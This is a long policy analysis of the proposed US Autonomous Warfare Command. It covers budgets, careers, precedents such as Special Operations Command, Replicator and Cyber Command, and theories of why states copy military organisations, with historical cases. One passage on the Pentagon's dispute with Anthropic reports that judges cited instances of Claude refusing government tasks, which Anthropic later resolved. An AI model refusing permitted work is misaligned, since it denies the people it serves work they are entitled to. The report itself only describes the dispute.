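The manager does not control the largest existing weapons programmes or the Navy's current medium-sized uncrewed vessel, and the deputy secretary settles disputes over budgets. Of the four powers, the manager has a large share of those over money and testing, some power over people, and none over the use of forces in operations, which the memo rules out. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who are preparing AUTOWARCOM, run this office.

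If an office can do this much, a command has to offer something more, and Hegseth's answer is permanence. In The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*, he argues that civilian leaders can provide urgency but that "lasting change must be anchored in military command structures". He has a point, since the next secretary could abolish the portfolio manager with another memo. Cancian prefers an agency like the Missile Defense Agency, which has a three-star head and its own large budget, and which develops a system and then passes it to the services. Such an agency would also outlast a secretary, without taking part in operations.

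A single buyer's mistake can also affect everyone. Sweeney compares the usual way of buying weapons to planting one seed and having to live with the fruit, whereas the Ukrainian military tries many kinds of drone and keeps those that work. One buyer could do the same by ordering small batches from many firms, but bulk discounts and common training push towards a few standard models. The case for centralising standards is stronger, because people often learn from having two competing drone designs but rarely from having two incompatible data formats.

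### Careers and shared lessons

A specialist's career depends on officers who may not value the speciality. Cyber Command, created in 2010, had to fill its teams from several career systems because each service decided how to organise the people it sent. According to *Cultural Change in Military Organizations*, an article on the Army's cyber branch, the Air Force had mostly renamed its existing communications career field in 2009. The Army created a cyber branch in 2014, equal in status to the infantry or artillery. The Navy set up a separate career field only after Congress intervened, nearly a decade after the Army.

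Hegseth now wants every service to introduce specialities for autonomous systems. But a separate career can produce people who understand their tools better than the units they support. *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* concludes that the Army's cyber specialists developed their own culture, which remained poorly integrated with the rest of the Army. William Hartman, who commanded the Army's first offensive cyber brigade, said in 2015 that cyber operators needed to "learn to speak infantry".

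The last benefit is that lessons can spread. If a battalion in Europe discovers that a certain jammer disables its drones, a central command can warn every other unit and change the next order of drones. The command needs no power over missions to do this, but it does need many units experimenting on their own so that it has lessons to pass on. Autonomy Global's *A Drone Combatant Command*, an opinion piece, recommends exercises, war games and the services' own laboratories for the same purpose. These routes are cheaper, but they leave each service free to ignore what another has learned. A commander with power over standards could require every service to apply the lesson.

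### Headquarters, budgets and a lobby for drones

A four-star command needs planners, lawyers, budget staff and liaison officers, and most of these jobs already exist elsewhere. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, expects the new headquarters to "duplicate functions provided elsewhere". Justin Logan of the libertarian Cato Institute notes that Hegseth wants to cut the number of four-star officers by 20 per cent. *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots*, the Responsible Statecraft article for which both were interviewed, also reports that the Pentagon had considered reducing its combatant commands from eleven to eight. CSIS thinks having fewer commands could reduce the burden of staffing component headquarters, but AUTOWARCOM would add a component in each service.

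None of these critics estimates what the duplication would cost. Even a large headquarters would cost little compared with the $54.6 billion requested for the autonomous warfare group. Delay may matter more than the expense. Mark Loeben, a retired Air Force general who led a drone unit, recalls in the Autonomy Global piece that in the early 2010s his team often had to coordinate with three combatant commands and the Joint Staff before it consulted the Air Force. A new command could add another round of consultation.

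Logan's sharper objection is that the command would become a "sales team" for robots, much as the Navy promotes naval spending. A commander whose budget and promotions depend on drones has a reason to recommend them even where artillery would be cheaper. Gary Sampson, a retired Marine intelligence officer, expects the command to seek a wider mission, as other commands have done. He and Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center both doubt that the command would be easy to close. This is a serious problem for the Senate committee, because its staff described the command as a temporary step before the services take over.

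Logan's comparison also supports the other side, because if every service promotes its own favourite equipment, drones may need their own advocate. The Air & Space Forces Association, which opposes section 917, also has an interest in the outcome. In the same letter, it thanks the senators for a requirement to keep at least 1,800 fighter aircraft and for multi-year purchases of the F-35. The association may still be right about drones, but it is defending spending that competes with them for funds. A command that lobbied for drones would do the most harm if it also evaluated them, because the other services could not rely on its test reports.

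### A technology used in every mission

The Air & Space Forces Association accepts that a combatant command can be a good buyer of highly specialised equipment, but denies that drones are such equipment. It argues that underwater drones should develop together with submarines, and ground robots with armoured vehicles. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, which publishes Responsible Statecraft, adds that many future robots will be part of a soldier's personal kit. James Poss, a retired Air Force general, told Autonomy Global that he wants autonomy in every weapon and operation, not something that another commander "must approve before buying or employing a drone".

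The objection is even stronger for AI in general. In its 2021 report, the national commission expected AI to enter "every facet of warfighting", from strategic decisions to back-office support (NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*). A command responsible for all of this would have a say in nearly everything the armed forces do, so it would either become a bottleneck or leave most decisions to others.

The Senate committee's staff draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that a technology used in every domain needs a command that can draw on every service. The two sides disagree partly because they have different powers in mind. Wide use is a good reason to share what stays the same from one mission to the next, such as data formats, test ranges and radio links, but a poor reason to share control of missions, which differ. For example, a drone that flies beside a fighter can use the same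 data link as a drone boat, but its operators have to train with the fighter pilots. Even Cyber Command works roughly this way, since the services' components carry out most cyber operations and the command coordinates them.

### Special Operations Command and its budget line

Special Operations Command is the main American precedent for giving a combatant command its own money. Since the late 1980s it has had a separate line in the defence budget, Major Force Program 11, which pays for whatever is peculiar to special operations. The services pay their people's salaries and supply standard equipment. For example, the Army provides the basic aircraft for a special operations helicopter, and the command pays for the modifications. The command can buy what its units need without first persuading a service to give up something else.

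GAO reported in 2015 that this funding had more than tripled, from about $3.1 billion in 2001 to $9.8 billion in 2014, after adjustment for inflation. Over the same period, authorised military positions in special operations rose 47 per cent, from about 42,800 to 62,800. The figures are consistent with Logan's prediction that a command with its own budget will expand, but they are weak evidence about lobbying because the United States was fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq for much of this time and relied heavily on special forces. GAO also found that Congress could not see the full cost of these forces, despite the separate budget line, because the services' contributions were scattered across budget documents that also covered other troops.

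The special operations model works partly because only a few per cent of the armed forces conduct special operations, and it is usually clear whether a piece of equipment is for them. The boundary is harder to draw with drones. If every infantry squad carries one, a budget for everything peculiar to unmanned systems would pay for a growing part of the ordinary Army. Section 917 would go further than the special operations model, since its budget category covers all resources for unmanned forces.

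### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and its successor

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was a weaker form of pooling, with shared experts and common tools but little power over the armed services. It began in 2018 under the Pentagon's chief information officer. A defence law later moved it under the deputy secretary and gave it limited authority to sign its own contracts, on a trial basis. Its director at the time, Michael Groen, told AFCEA that this authority would let the center offer "a much broader array" of services. The change suggests that the center originally had too little power over money to do its job.

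The center had little time to use its new authority before the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office absorbed it in 2022. After that office moved in August 2025, the Pentagon's central AI staff had worked under three senior officials in about seven years. If a leader needs a year to learn the job, as Sweeney's source said, such frequent reorganisations waste much of the time available.

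GAO's reports from this period describe how little the Pentagon knew centrally about its own AI work. In February 2022 GAO reported that the department had at least 685 AI projects as of April 2021, nearly three years after the center opened. In December 2023 it found that the Pentagon had still not fully defined its AI workforce and so could not say who belonged to it. An organisation cannot move scarce experts to the most urgent work without knowing who they are. Hegseth's order for data catalogues points to the same weakness, because common data had been one of the center's original tasks.

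The center's record shows that a coordinating office gets few of the benefits of pooling AI experts when the services can decline to take part. It does not show that pooling itself fails, because the center never controlled most of the experts, the money or the data.

### Replicator's target and result

Replicator had stronger political backing and a much narrower task. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that the programme would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. Press reports around the deadline said that hundreds had been delivered. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon dissolved the programme in 2025 after technical hurdles and procurement problems.

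People disagree about why the drone programme fell short. The Senate staff blame the lack of a coherent way to turn the drones into trained units. If they are right, someone must train units centrally as well as buy the drones centrally, which is an argument for a command. Others blame technical and procurement problems. Both explanations may be true, but the second is not a reason to found a command, since a four-star officer cannot make unfinished software work or a small factory produce faster.

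Replicator's two-year deadline also makes it hard to judge, because new careers and training schools take longer than that to set up. The programme tested whether central attention can speed up purchases, but it hardly tested the slower benefits of pooling.

### Cyber Command's dependence on the services

Cyber Command still depends on the services to recruit its people and manage most of their careers, so it can lose skilled operators because of rules it does not set. GAO reported in 2022 that training one of the command's most skilled operators, who work inside enemy networks, took one to three years and cost between $220,000 and $500,000. Yet the Army and the Marine Corps did not clearly define how long graduates had to stay in the service afterwards, so an operator could leave soon after finishing the course.

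In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can the Latest Plan for CYBERCOM Stave Off Calls for a New Service?*, one critic says the staffing problems arise because cyber is no other service's first priority, and thinks the command's latest plan for generating forces treats only symptoms. Joshua Stiefel, a former congressional staff member who co-chairs a commission on the subject, also thinks the problem is force generation, not the command itself.

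Duplication also remains. In 2025, fifteen years after Cyber Command was founded, GAO counted almost 440 cyber organisations and recommended that the Pentagon look into merging similar training courses. Pooling one part of the workforce has left the rest of the structure in place. The count cannot show whether the command has reduced duplication, because the number might be higher without it.

AUTOWARCOM is likely to have the same difficulty, because its people would also come from service components. Drone pilots are probably easier to replace than elite cyber operators, since basic training to fly a small drone is much shorter. The engineers who write its software will be harder to find, and the services will want to keep them.

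### Expertise that belongs to private firms

A command can pool only government employees. Most of the people who train the leading AI models work for private companies, and the armed forces buy access to those models. GenAI.mil, for example, is a Pentagon website that offers a specialised version of a Google AI tool. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows the practical effects of this dependence.

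Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account of what followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered officials to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

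The government relied on two laws, and the courts have split. In August a federal court in California rejected one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority found it enough to uphold the designation that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates. The judges also cited instances in which Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved them.

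Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In late November the request was still pending and the designation remained in force.

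Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that the department does not use Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports his complaint that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the two prohibitions described in the court's opinion. It also reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, which suggests that the models were hard to replace quickly.

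A central command would not have prevented the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Hegseth was already negotiating for the whole department, with its full bargaining power, and Anthropic still refused. Because the Pentagon acted as one buyer, the break also affected every service at once. With separate contracts, a service that used Claude only for logistics might have accepted the company's terms.

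Pooled experts could still make the department less dependent on any one firm. They could test competing models on the same military tasks, keep data in a form that several models can use, and write contracts that allow a quick change of supplier. Few of these jobs require the ability to train a leading model, and a single team could do them for all the services. But when Claude refused the government's tasks, Anthropic resolved the problem, and a central command would still have to ask the company that built the model to fix this kind of problem.

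## Why states copy each other's military organisations

AUTOWARCOM does not yet have a commander, settled powers or any results, so a government that copied it now could not know whether the benefits of pooling experts outweigh the drawbacks. Yet states have often adopted foreign military designs on little evidence. Scholars explain this by fear of losing a war, the wish to look like a modern military, help from allies, and the interests of officers at home. The motive matters because a government that wants prestige can stop once it has opened a headquarters, while one that fears defeat has a reason to turn the new organisation into a working force.

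### Fear of losing

Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known explanation in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of neorealism, which explains states' behaviour by the distribution of power among them. He assumed that states want at least to survive and that no authority above them will protect them. A state that ignores a rival's better way of fighting therefore risks defeat. He concluded that competition makes states alike, because they imitate the innovations of the most capable country.

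Copying is also easier and less risky than inventing, because the practice has already worked, according to Waltz's reasoning as restated by Defense Priorities. Governments find such practices by watching other countries' wars.

Waltz's theory explains a general tendency to copy but explains little about which states copy, when, and from whom. João Resende-Santos tried to fill this gap in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), a study of Argentina, Brazil and Chile. He argues that the size of the threat determines how soon and how thoroughly a state copies, and that states copy those that have proven successful, above all by winning a major war. After Prussia defeated France in 1870–71, South American governments turned to the Prussian army as a model, and France began to copy parts of it. In a review quoted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), the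 historian Andrew Kirkendall agrees that this victory prompted the copying. He adds that the three countries had already adopted British naval practices, so they did not copy everything from one power.

A state may copy one country's military because it fears another. Fear of Chile led Argentina to reform its army, using Germany as the model. Resende-Santos (2009), in *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930*, quotes the Argentine war minister, who warned in 1896 that it was "no longer possible to improvise armies as in the past". Two years later, an Argentine journalist complained of a "military imbalance" in Chile's favour.

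The Senate committee's interest in the Ukrainian and Russian drone forces also fits this version better than Waltz's. Neither country has the world's most capable military, but both have tested their drone units in a long war.

This explanation would be doubtful if safe states adopted a design as early as endangered ones, or if governments kept copying a military that had just lost. A weaker objection is that some threatened states copy late or only in part. Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, accepts this and explains it by differences in state power, meaning a government's ability to draw money and people from its own society. A government that cannot collect taxes or enforce conscription may want the foreign system and still be unable to build it. But if every case of slow copying is taken as a sign of a weak state, slow copying can never count as evidence against the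 theory. A fair test therefore has to measure state power before looking at who copied.

### Legitimacy and professional fashion

Organisations can also become alike without becoming more effective. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell made this argument about organisations in general in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). They described three pressures, which work on armed forces roughly as follows:

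- Coercive pressure comes from those on whom an organisation depends. A donor may insist on a certain command structure before it sends equipment.
- Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. If a defence ministry cannot tell what will work, it can copy a respected military and defend the choice later.
- Normative pressure comes from a profession. Officers who attend the same staff colleges and read the same journals learn the same idea of what a competent military looks like.

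The political scientist Theo Farrell applied this reasoning to armies. His *Transnational Norms and Military Development* (2001) studies Ireland after independence. Irish officers had fought the British as guerrillas, and fear of Britain should have led them to keep the methods that had worked. Instead, they built a small conventional army on British lines, which had little hope of stopping a British invasion. Farrell argues that they did this because they shared an international idea of what a professional army is. But copying Britain was also convenient, because British manuals were in English and British equipment was close at hand.

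Mimetic pressure is easy to confuse with fear of losing, because both lead an uncertain government to copy a successful one. But a government that fears defeat has a reason to test the new organisation and change the parts that do not suit its own wars. A government under mimetic pressure mainly wants to look modern, so it can keep a useless part because the original has one. Mimetic pressure is probably strong in military AI, where results are hard to measure and much of the evidence is secret.

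The sociologist Jens Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, objects that research in this tradition has concentrated on similarity and overlooked how institutions diverge. The pressures that DiMaggio and Powell describe can also produce differences. For example, if two rival powers each press their client states to adopt the patron's design, coercive pressure will produce two groups of states with different designs.

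The legitimacy explanation would be weaker if there were evidence that states selected the design carefully, that states with few ties to the leading militaries adopted it as early as those with many, or that governments abolished their copies as soon as these performed badly.

### Help from allies

An ally can make copying easier by sending instructors, opening its staff colleges to the other state's officers and selling equipment that suits its own way of organising units. It can also press a state to copy by attaching conditions to its help. Even without conditions, a government may want a counterpart to its ally's command so that the two can exchange data and orders in a joint operation. States can also buy some of this help from countries that are not allies, as South American governments did when they hired French and German training missions.

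The ally's aims matter too. During the Cold War, the United States trained Indonesian officers mainly to keep communism out of Indonesia and was less interested in remodelling the Indonesian army. American training made no measurable difference to how successfully officers ended their careers.

Alliances can also reduce copying, because a state that relies on a strong protector has less need for its own version of every military organisation. This makes it hard to test whether help from allies explains copying just by comparing how often allies and other states copy. A better test is to compare when states founded their commands with when they had contact with allies. Help from allies explains little if governments founded their commands before allied instructors arrived, or if states without a patron founded theirs just as early.

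### Domestic interest

Officers and officials may want a new organisation for its budget, its senior posts or its independence from a rival service. A foreign example helps them because politicians can rarely judge a military technology themselves, but they understand the claim that another country already has a command for it. In this explanation, officers want the organisation before they find the example, and without the example they would still ask for money and cite something else.

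British doctrine shows how difficult it is to separate copying from domestic politics. *Sources of military change* (Morgan-Owen, Fox and Gould) examines the British armed forces' enthusiasm for "multi-domain" thinking, or planning operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks together. The phrase is also prominent in American doctrine, so its use in Britain looks like copying. But *The politics of future war* (Morgan-Owen and Gould, 2022) connects British doctrine to disputes between officers and civilian leaders over budgets and strategic posture. *Political soldiers* (Gould and Morgan-Owen, 2022) traces a series of ambitious military documents to the period between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, when the government also published its own review of defence and foreign policy. An ambitious document could therefore help the military argue for what it wanted.

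Domestic politics can also stop a state from copying another's military organisation. Blessing summarises a study by Ryan Grauer of Argentina, Brazil and Chile, where groups of officers who opposed adopting German doctrine stalled or sabotaged the reform. The larger the opposing group, the less likely the army was to fully implement the doctrine. In Europe, states were more likely to replace mercenaries with citizen armies after a defeat and when their rulers were divided or indifferent about the change. Reformers could cite the defeat as a reason for change, and the division among rulers kept opponents from blocking the reform.

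Evidence that civilians imposed a foreign design on unwilling officers, or that a new command brought nobody a larger budget or a higher rank, would count against this explanation. Domestic interest also needs to be combined with one of the other explanations, because citing a foreign command wins money only if politicians already fear, admire or depend on the other country.

### Money, flexibility and culture

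Many states that want to copy an organisation cannot. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz (2010) sets out adoption-capacity theory, which argues that a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the organisational capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Rich, established powers can adopt an expensive innovation that fits their existing habits and keep their lead. Newcomers may overtake them when an innovation is cheap but requires a military to reorganise itself, because newcomers have fewer habits to break. States that cannot adopt an innovation look for alternatives, such as an alliance with a country that can.

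Organisational capacity is hard to measure. Horowitz used an organisation's age as one indicator, assuming that older organisations resist change more. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international relations, reject this measure in his work on terrorist groups and prefer size. The choice of measure matters for new commands, because a one-year-old command can belong to a very large defence ministry with decades-old rules.

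To open the headquarters of a central technical command, a state needs an office, a few hundred staff and a general, most of which it can take from existing organisations. Giving the command control over budgets and careers is much harder, because the state has to take that control away from the services. Horowitz's theory therefore suggests that commands without much of this control will spread quickly, while those that have it will spread slowly.

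Culture also limits copying. In *Cultural Foundations of Military Diffusion* (2006), Emily Goldman argues that a foreign practice spreads more easily when the values behind it fit those of the adopting society and its armed forces. Where they clash, the adopter may reject the practice or change it. For instance, a design that lets junior operators alter software during a battle would work better in a military that trusts its junior ranks than in one that expects them to wait for orders. Because culture is easily used to explain whatever money and threat do not, a researcher testing this argument has to describe the relevant values before the adopter makes its choice.

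### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

Waltz and many later writers assumed that latecomers have an advantage because they can use the leaders' research without paying for it. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that this advantage has mostly disappeared, mainly because weapons have become far more complex. Before the First World War, imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to match American fighter jets, despite globalisation and cyber espionage.

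Simple arithmetic shows why complexity matters. A machine with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts that might interfere with each other. With 10 parts there are 45 pairs, and with 100 parts there are 4,950. Small faults add up as well. If a machine needs 1,000 parts to work, each part works 99.9 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, the whole machine works with a probability of

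$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

In practice, engineers use backup systems and much more reliable parts, but a latecomer has to learn how to make those parts and fit them together. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli write that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. They list engines and aerospace software among the technologies in which China lagged at the time.

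Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people have it from experience and cannot fully write it down. Former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, quoted by Gilli and Gilli in War on the Rocks, wrote that knowledge that cannot be written down is very hard to steal.

The article started debates in its own journal, with Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2019), and in the magazine The Diplomat, with Robert Farley's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). Farley answers that complexity is only one obstacle to copying. Export controls, patents and treaties against proliferation also slow it, and states would hardly need such treaties if the technology were hard enough to copy without them. He also thinks Gilli and Gilli say too little about the arms trade, since a country that cannot build a fighter may be able to buy one.

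Both objections are relevant to military AI. Anyone who obtains a trained model's file can copy the model exactly, which nobody can do with a jet engine, and many drones use commercial parts. The argument from complexity is therefore weaker for models and drones than for fighters. It is stronger for the complete system of drones, radio links, software and trained crews, because those parts have to work together while an enemy jams the radio links.

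A government can easily copy the formal structure of a foreign command, because no patent or export licence protects an organisation chart and public laws and speeches describe much of it. Making the copy work in practice is hard, because the skill of the original command's staff is largely tacit.

### Copying a model, a principle or a name

What a state copies can be more or less specific. Blessing uses the Prussian army as an example of model diffusion and lists the features that Resende-Santos identified in it:

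- short active service by conscripts, mostly in their home districts, followed by duty in a trained reserve
- separate education for staff officers
- a general staff divided into departments by function
- wide autonomy for that staff from civilian leaders

The French system of the time differed on each point. Its soldiers served seven years or more, its staff officers had little special education, and its general staff was weak and firmly under civilian control. A researcher can therefore count the features a South American army took from each system. The Soviet model that Arab states adopted has even more features to count, since Michael Eisenstadt and Kenneth Pollack list twelve.

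The American programme of military "transformation" spread by principle diffusion. European members of NATO adopted ideas such as networked forces and expeditions abroad, and each country worked out for itself what they meant. When there is no blueprint to copy, most of the differences between countries appear after their governments have accepted the idea.

Scholars do not always specify which kind they mean. Goldman describes two models of aircraft carrier warfare. The United States and Japan built their fleets around carriers and used them to attack, whereas Britain added carriers to its existing doctrine and gave them a mostly defensive role. Horowitz defines carrier warfare as a single broad principle, the use of carriers as mobile airfields in place of naval guns. A study that looks for one specific model will find fewer copies than one that counts every navy that accepted the general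 principle.

AUTOWARCOM's powers are still unsettled, so it is not yet a model in this sense. A rival that founded its own command now could copy only the principle that autonomous systems should have their own headquarters.

Blessing also criticises researchers for treating the decision to adopt something as the same as implementing it. A government can announce a command and appoint a commander but leave budgets and people where they were, which copies the form of the foreign organisation without gaining its ability. Researchers who record only founding dates would count this as a success, while those who record only results may overlook the attempt to copy.

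### Observable signs

The explanations predict different patterns, which the table compares. The last row describes states that found similar organisations without copying.

| Explanation | Who adopts first | Whom they cite | How close the design is | Do threatened states move sooner? | Does ability follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing | States with a strong or fast-improving rival | The rival as the reason, a recent winner as the model | Close in the parts that won, adapted elsewhere | Yes | Usually, if the state has the money and flexibility |
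| Legitimacy and fashion | States with the closest professional ties to leading militaries | Prestigious militaries and "modern" practice | Close in names and structure, including parts of little local use | No | Often not |
| Help from allies | States that depend on a patron or plan to fight beside it | The ally, or alliance standards | Close where the two forces have to connect | Only if the patron helps them first | Mostly while the help lasts |
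| Domestic interest | States where a strong faction faces a decision on budgets or reorganisation | Whichever foreign example suits the faction | Close in the parts that bring money and rank | No, the timing follows domestic politics | Only if the faction needs results to keep its money |
| Independent invention | States that meet the problem first | Their own wars, failures and inquiries | Similar only where the problem leaves few options | Only if the threat is itself the problem | No fixed pattern |

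The column on citations needs the most caution. A minister who wants money from parliament will mention a dangerous rival whatever the real motive, so internal papers are better evidence than speeches. Closeness of design is useful evidence mainly in model diffusion. If only a principle has spread, two states that copied each other may look no more alike than two that did not. Ability takes time to develop and also depends on money, so a weak command does not prove that its founders wanted only prestige.

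Independent invention is the hardest to rule out. Most scholars define diffusion, as Blessing reports, as a process in which earlier adoptions by others systematically change the probability that a state will adopt. Without copying, those earlier adoptions should make no difference once a researcher accounts for the state's own circumstances:

$$\Pr(A_{i,t} \mid X_{i,t},\, N_{i,t-1}) = \Pr(A_{i,t} \mid X_{i,t})$$

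Here *A* is the event that state *i* founds the organisation in year *t*, *X* is the state's own circumstances, such as its wealth, threats and experience with the technology, and *N* is the earlier adoptions elsewhere. Many foundings within a few years do not show that the two sides of the formula differ. If cheap drones appear on every battlefield at once, many states may reorganise at the same time without copying each other.

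Documents can help establish whether one state copied another when statistics cannot. If a ministry drafted its plan before the foreign command became public, it did not copy that command. Study visits, translated regulations and foreign advisers on the planning team suggest copying.

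## What the record shows, from general staffs to space forces

If states copy a military organisation because they fear its founder, the founder's rivals should be the first to copy it, and they should adopt the parts that made it dangerous. Five historical cases allow a rough test: general staffs, independent air forces, the bodies that built the atomic bomb, the Advanced Research Projects Agency and space forces. A rival responded within weeks only in the case of the atomic bomb, when the United States had just used two. In the other cases, rivals took between four years and more than fifty.

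### General staffs after 1866 and 1871

The Prussian General Staff was a corps of officers trained to plan and direct operations. Wilkinson's *The Brain of an Army* explained to British readers in 1890 that Prussia separated a general's administrative work from the work that bore directly on fighting, and trained a special group of officers for the second kind. Their chief, Helmuth von Moltke, commanded no troops but drafted the orders that the king issued. Like a central technical command, the staff pooled a scarce skill that the whole army needed, though that skill was planning, not a technology. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, foreign observers gave the staff much of the credit.

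Of the four countries considered here, only France had a direct reason to fear Prussia. Austria's defeat at Sadowa in 1866 made the French realise how far behind they were, according to Chemins de mémoire's *Understanding the Franco-Prussian War*. The government tried to close the gap with the Niel Act, an army reform of 1868, but it fell short, and two years later France went to war and lost. Among these five cases, France most clearly suffered for failing to copy in time, although it lacked trained reserves as well as a good staff.

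France did not fully copy the Prussian military system even after Prussia defeated it. In 1874 a committee of the French National Assembly wrote that France had to prepare its forces in peacetime to have them ready for war. But Engelsberg Ideas' *How France overcame defeat in the Franco-Prussian War* recounts that Adolphe Thiers, president until 1873, and conservative officers had resisted adopting the complete system, and that France centralised command in a military staff only in the 1890s.

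Japan moved sooner, though it had much less to fear from Prussia. Yamagata Aritomo, later army minister, chief of the general staff and prime minister, toured Europe in 1869–70 to study its armies. Krebs (2016) writes in *Japan und die preußische Armee* that the victory over France strengthened Yamagata's admiration for Prussia, but that he did not yet think Japan was ready for the Prussian system. Japan founded a general staff independent of the army ministry in 1878, and from 1885 a Prussian officer, Jakob Meckel, taught at its staff college.

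The United States won its war against Spain in 1898, but the campaign was so badly organised that it caused a public scandal. Elihu Root, a corporate lawyer, became secretary of war the next year. The U.S. Army's *The War Department From Root To Marshall* describes his case for reform. Five War Department bureaus helped supply electricity to the coastal forts, and Root could spend half a day settling a quarrel between them. He cited the German General Staff as a model, as well as the US Navy's General Board and the way railroads and steel companies ran their business. In a 1902 report quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Defective at the Top'* (1961), he complained that the Army lacked "the directing brain which every army must have". His argument was about waste and confusion in Washington and did not depend on a German threat.

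Congress created the American staff in February 1903. Unlike its German model, which had no administrative duties, Root's staff also had to supervise the bureaus, and daily disputes left it little time for planning. The bureau chiefs resisted, and in 1906 Root's successor, William Howard Taft, restricted the staff to "purely military" matters. For a time the chief of staff ranked in practice below an officer he was legally supposed to supervise. The U.S. Army history calls Leonard Wood, who took over in 1910, the first effective holder of the post. By the time Wood's ally Henry Stimson left office as secretary of war in 1913, Stimson could mobilise a division with one short telegram. He thought the old system would have needed fifty or sixty. But Wood and Stimson had little control over money, and a hostile committee chairman in Congress kept the staff small until 1916.

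Britain was slow to copy the Prussian general staff, although the model was well known there. Newspapers carried much talk of imitating it, but Wilkinson thought very few of those involved knew what it was. In 1890 a royal commission under Lord Hartington recommended a "general staff" that Wilkinson thought bore little resemblance to the Prussian one. The chief of the proposed staff would have advised a civilian minister, and the plan did not say who would command the army in a war. Wilkinson suspected that the politicians on the commission cared more about controlling the army than about preparing it to fight.

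Some soldiers opposed copying for better reasons. Lord Roberts, then commander in India, wrote to Wilkinson in 1891 that the German system had succeeded "under exceptional circumstances" and with an exceptional man in charge. He argued that a king who was not a professional soldier needed a Moltke, but that a professional commander would resent one. The Germans did not treat the arrangement as universal either, since their navy chose a commanding admiral instead. Britain created a true general staff after the Boer War of 1899–1902, in which the army had performed poorly. Christopher Bassford, a historian of military thought, lists it among several major reforms of those years, which included replacing the commander-in-chief with a chief of the general staff.

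Armies that copied Prussia had widely varying results. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Some Foreign and Other Views of War*, from 1914, describes the shock in Berlin at the defeats of the Turkish army, which German staff officers had trained for years. The Germans consoled themselves with Japan's victory over Russia at Mukden in 1905, because the Japanese army had also learned from them. Since both armies had German teachers, the teaching cannot explain much of the difference in their results.

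### Independent air forces after 1918

Britain combined the air arms of its army and navy into the Royal Air Force (RAF), the first independent air force, on 1 April 1918. German bombing raids had prompted the merger, according to Timewise Traveller's *The War in the Air*. Britain was therefore responding to a visible shock rather than copying Germany, which had no independent air force.

IRSEM's *1er avril 1918 Royal Air Force* (2025), from the French defence ministry's research institute, calls the RAF a creation of circumstance. The army and navy wanted their aircraft back, and the government began abolishing the new service as soon as the fighting ended. Winston Churchill, the minister responsible for both the army and the air force, stopped it.

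The historian Mark Wells describes the RAF as a prototype for independent air forces around the world, but Britain's rivals were not the first to copy it. Australia, a member of the British Empire, formed its air force in 1920–21, according to Alex Spencer's dissertation on imperial air defence. Italy, a wartime ally, followed in 1923 and France, another ally, in 1933. Germany founded the Luftwaffe openly in 1935, but its delay is poor evidence about whether fear drives copying, because the peace treaty of 1919 had banned it from having military aircraft. Close ties and professional fashion explain the early adopters better than fear of Britain does.

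The United States did not create a separate air force until 1947. The Cato Institute's *Space Force* recounts that American airmen had long wanted to escape the control of ground commanders and could cite the RAF as an example. By 1947 they had a stronger case, because a large official survey had assessed the bombing of Germany and Japan, and most people expected nuclear weapons, carried mainly by bombers, to dominate future wars. The new service started with 304,000 people and thousands of aircraft.

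The 29-year delay in creating an independent air force did the United States no obvious harm. It built an enormous air force inside the Army and fought the Second World War with it. Independence then led to about a decade of bitter conflict with the other services. Separation also caused problems in other countries. After Italy's air force became independent, its leaders neglected support for ground troops because they feared it would undermine that independence, according to *Giulio Douhet and the Doctrine of Air Power in Italy*. The wars in Ethiopia and Spain showed that such support mattered but did not settle the question. In Britain, the Royal Navy did not regain full control of its carrier aircraft until 1939. The American and Japanese navies had kept their own aviation throughout, and in 1941 they were the leaders in carrier warfare.

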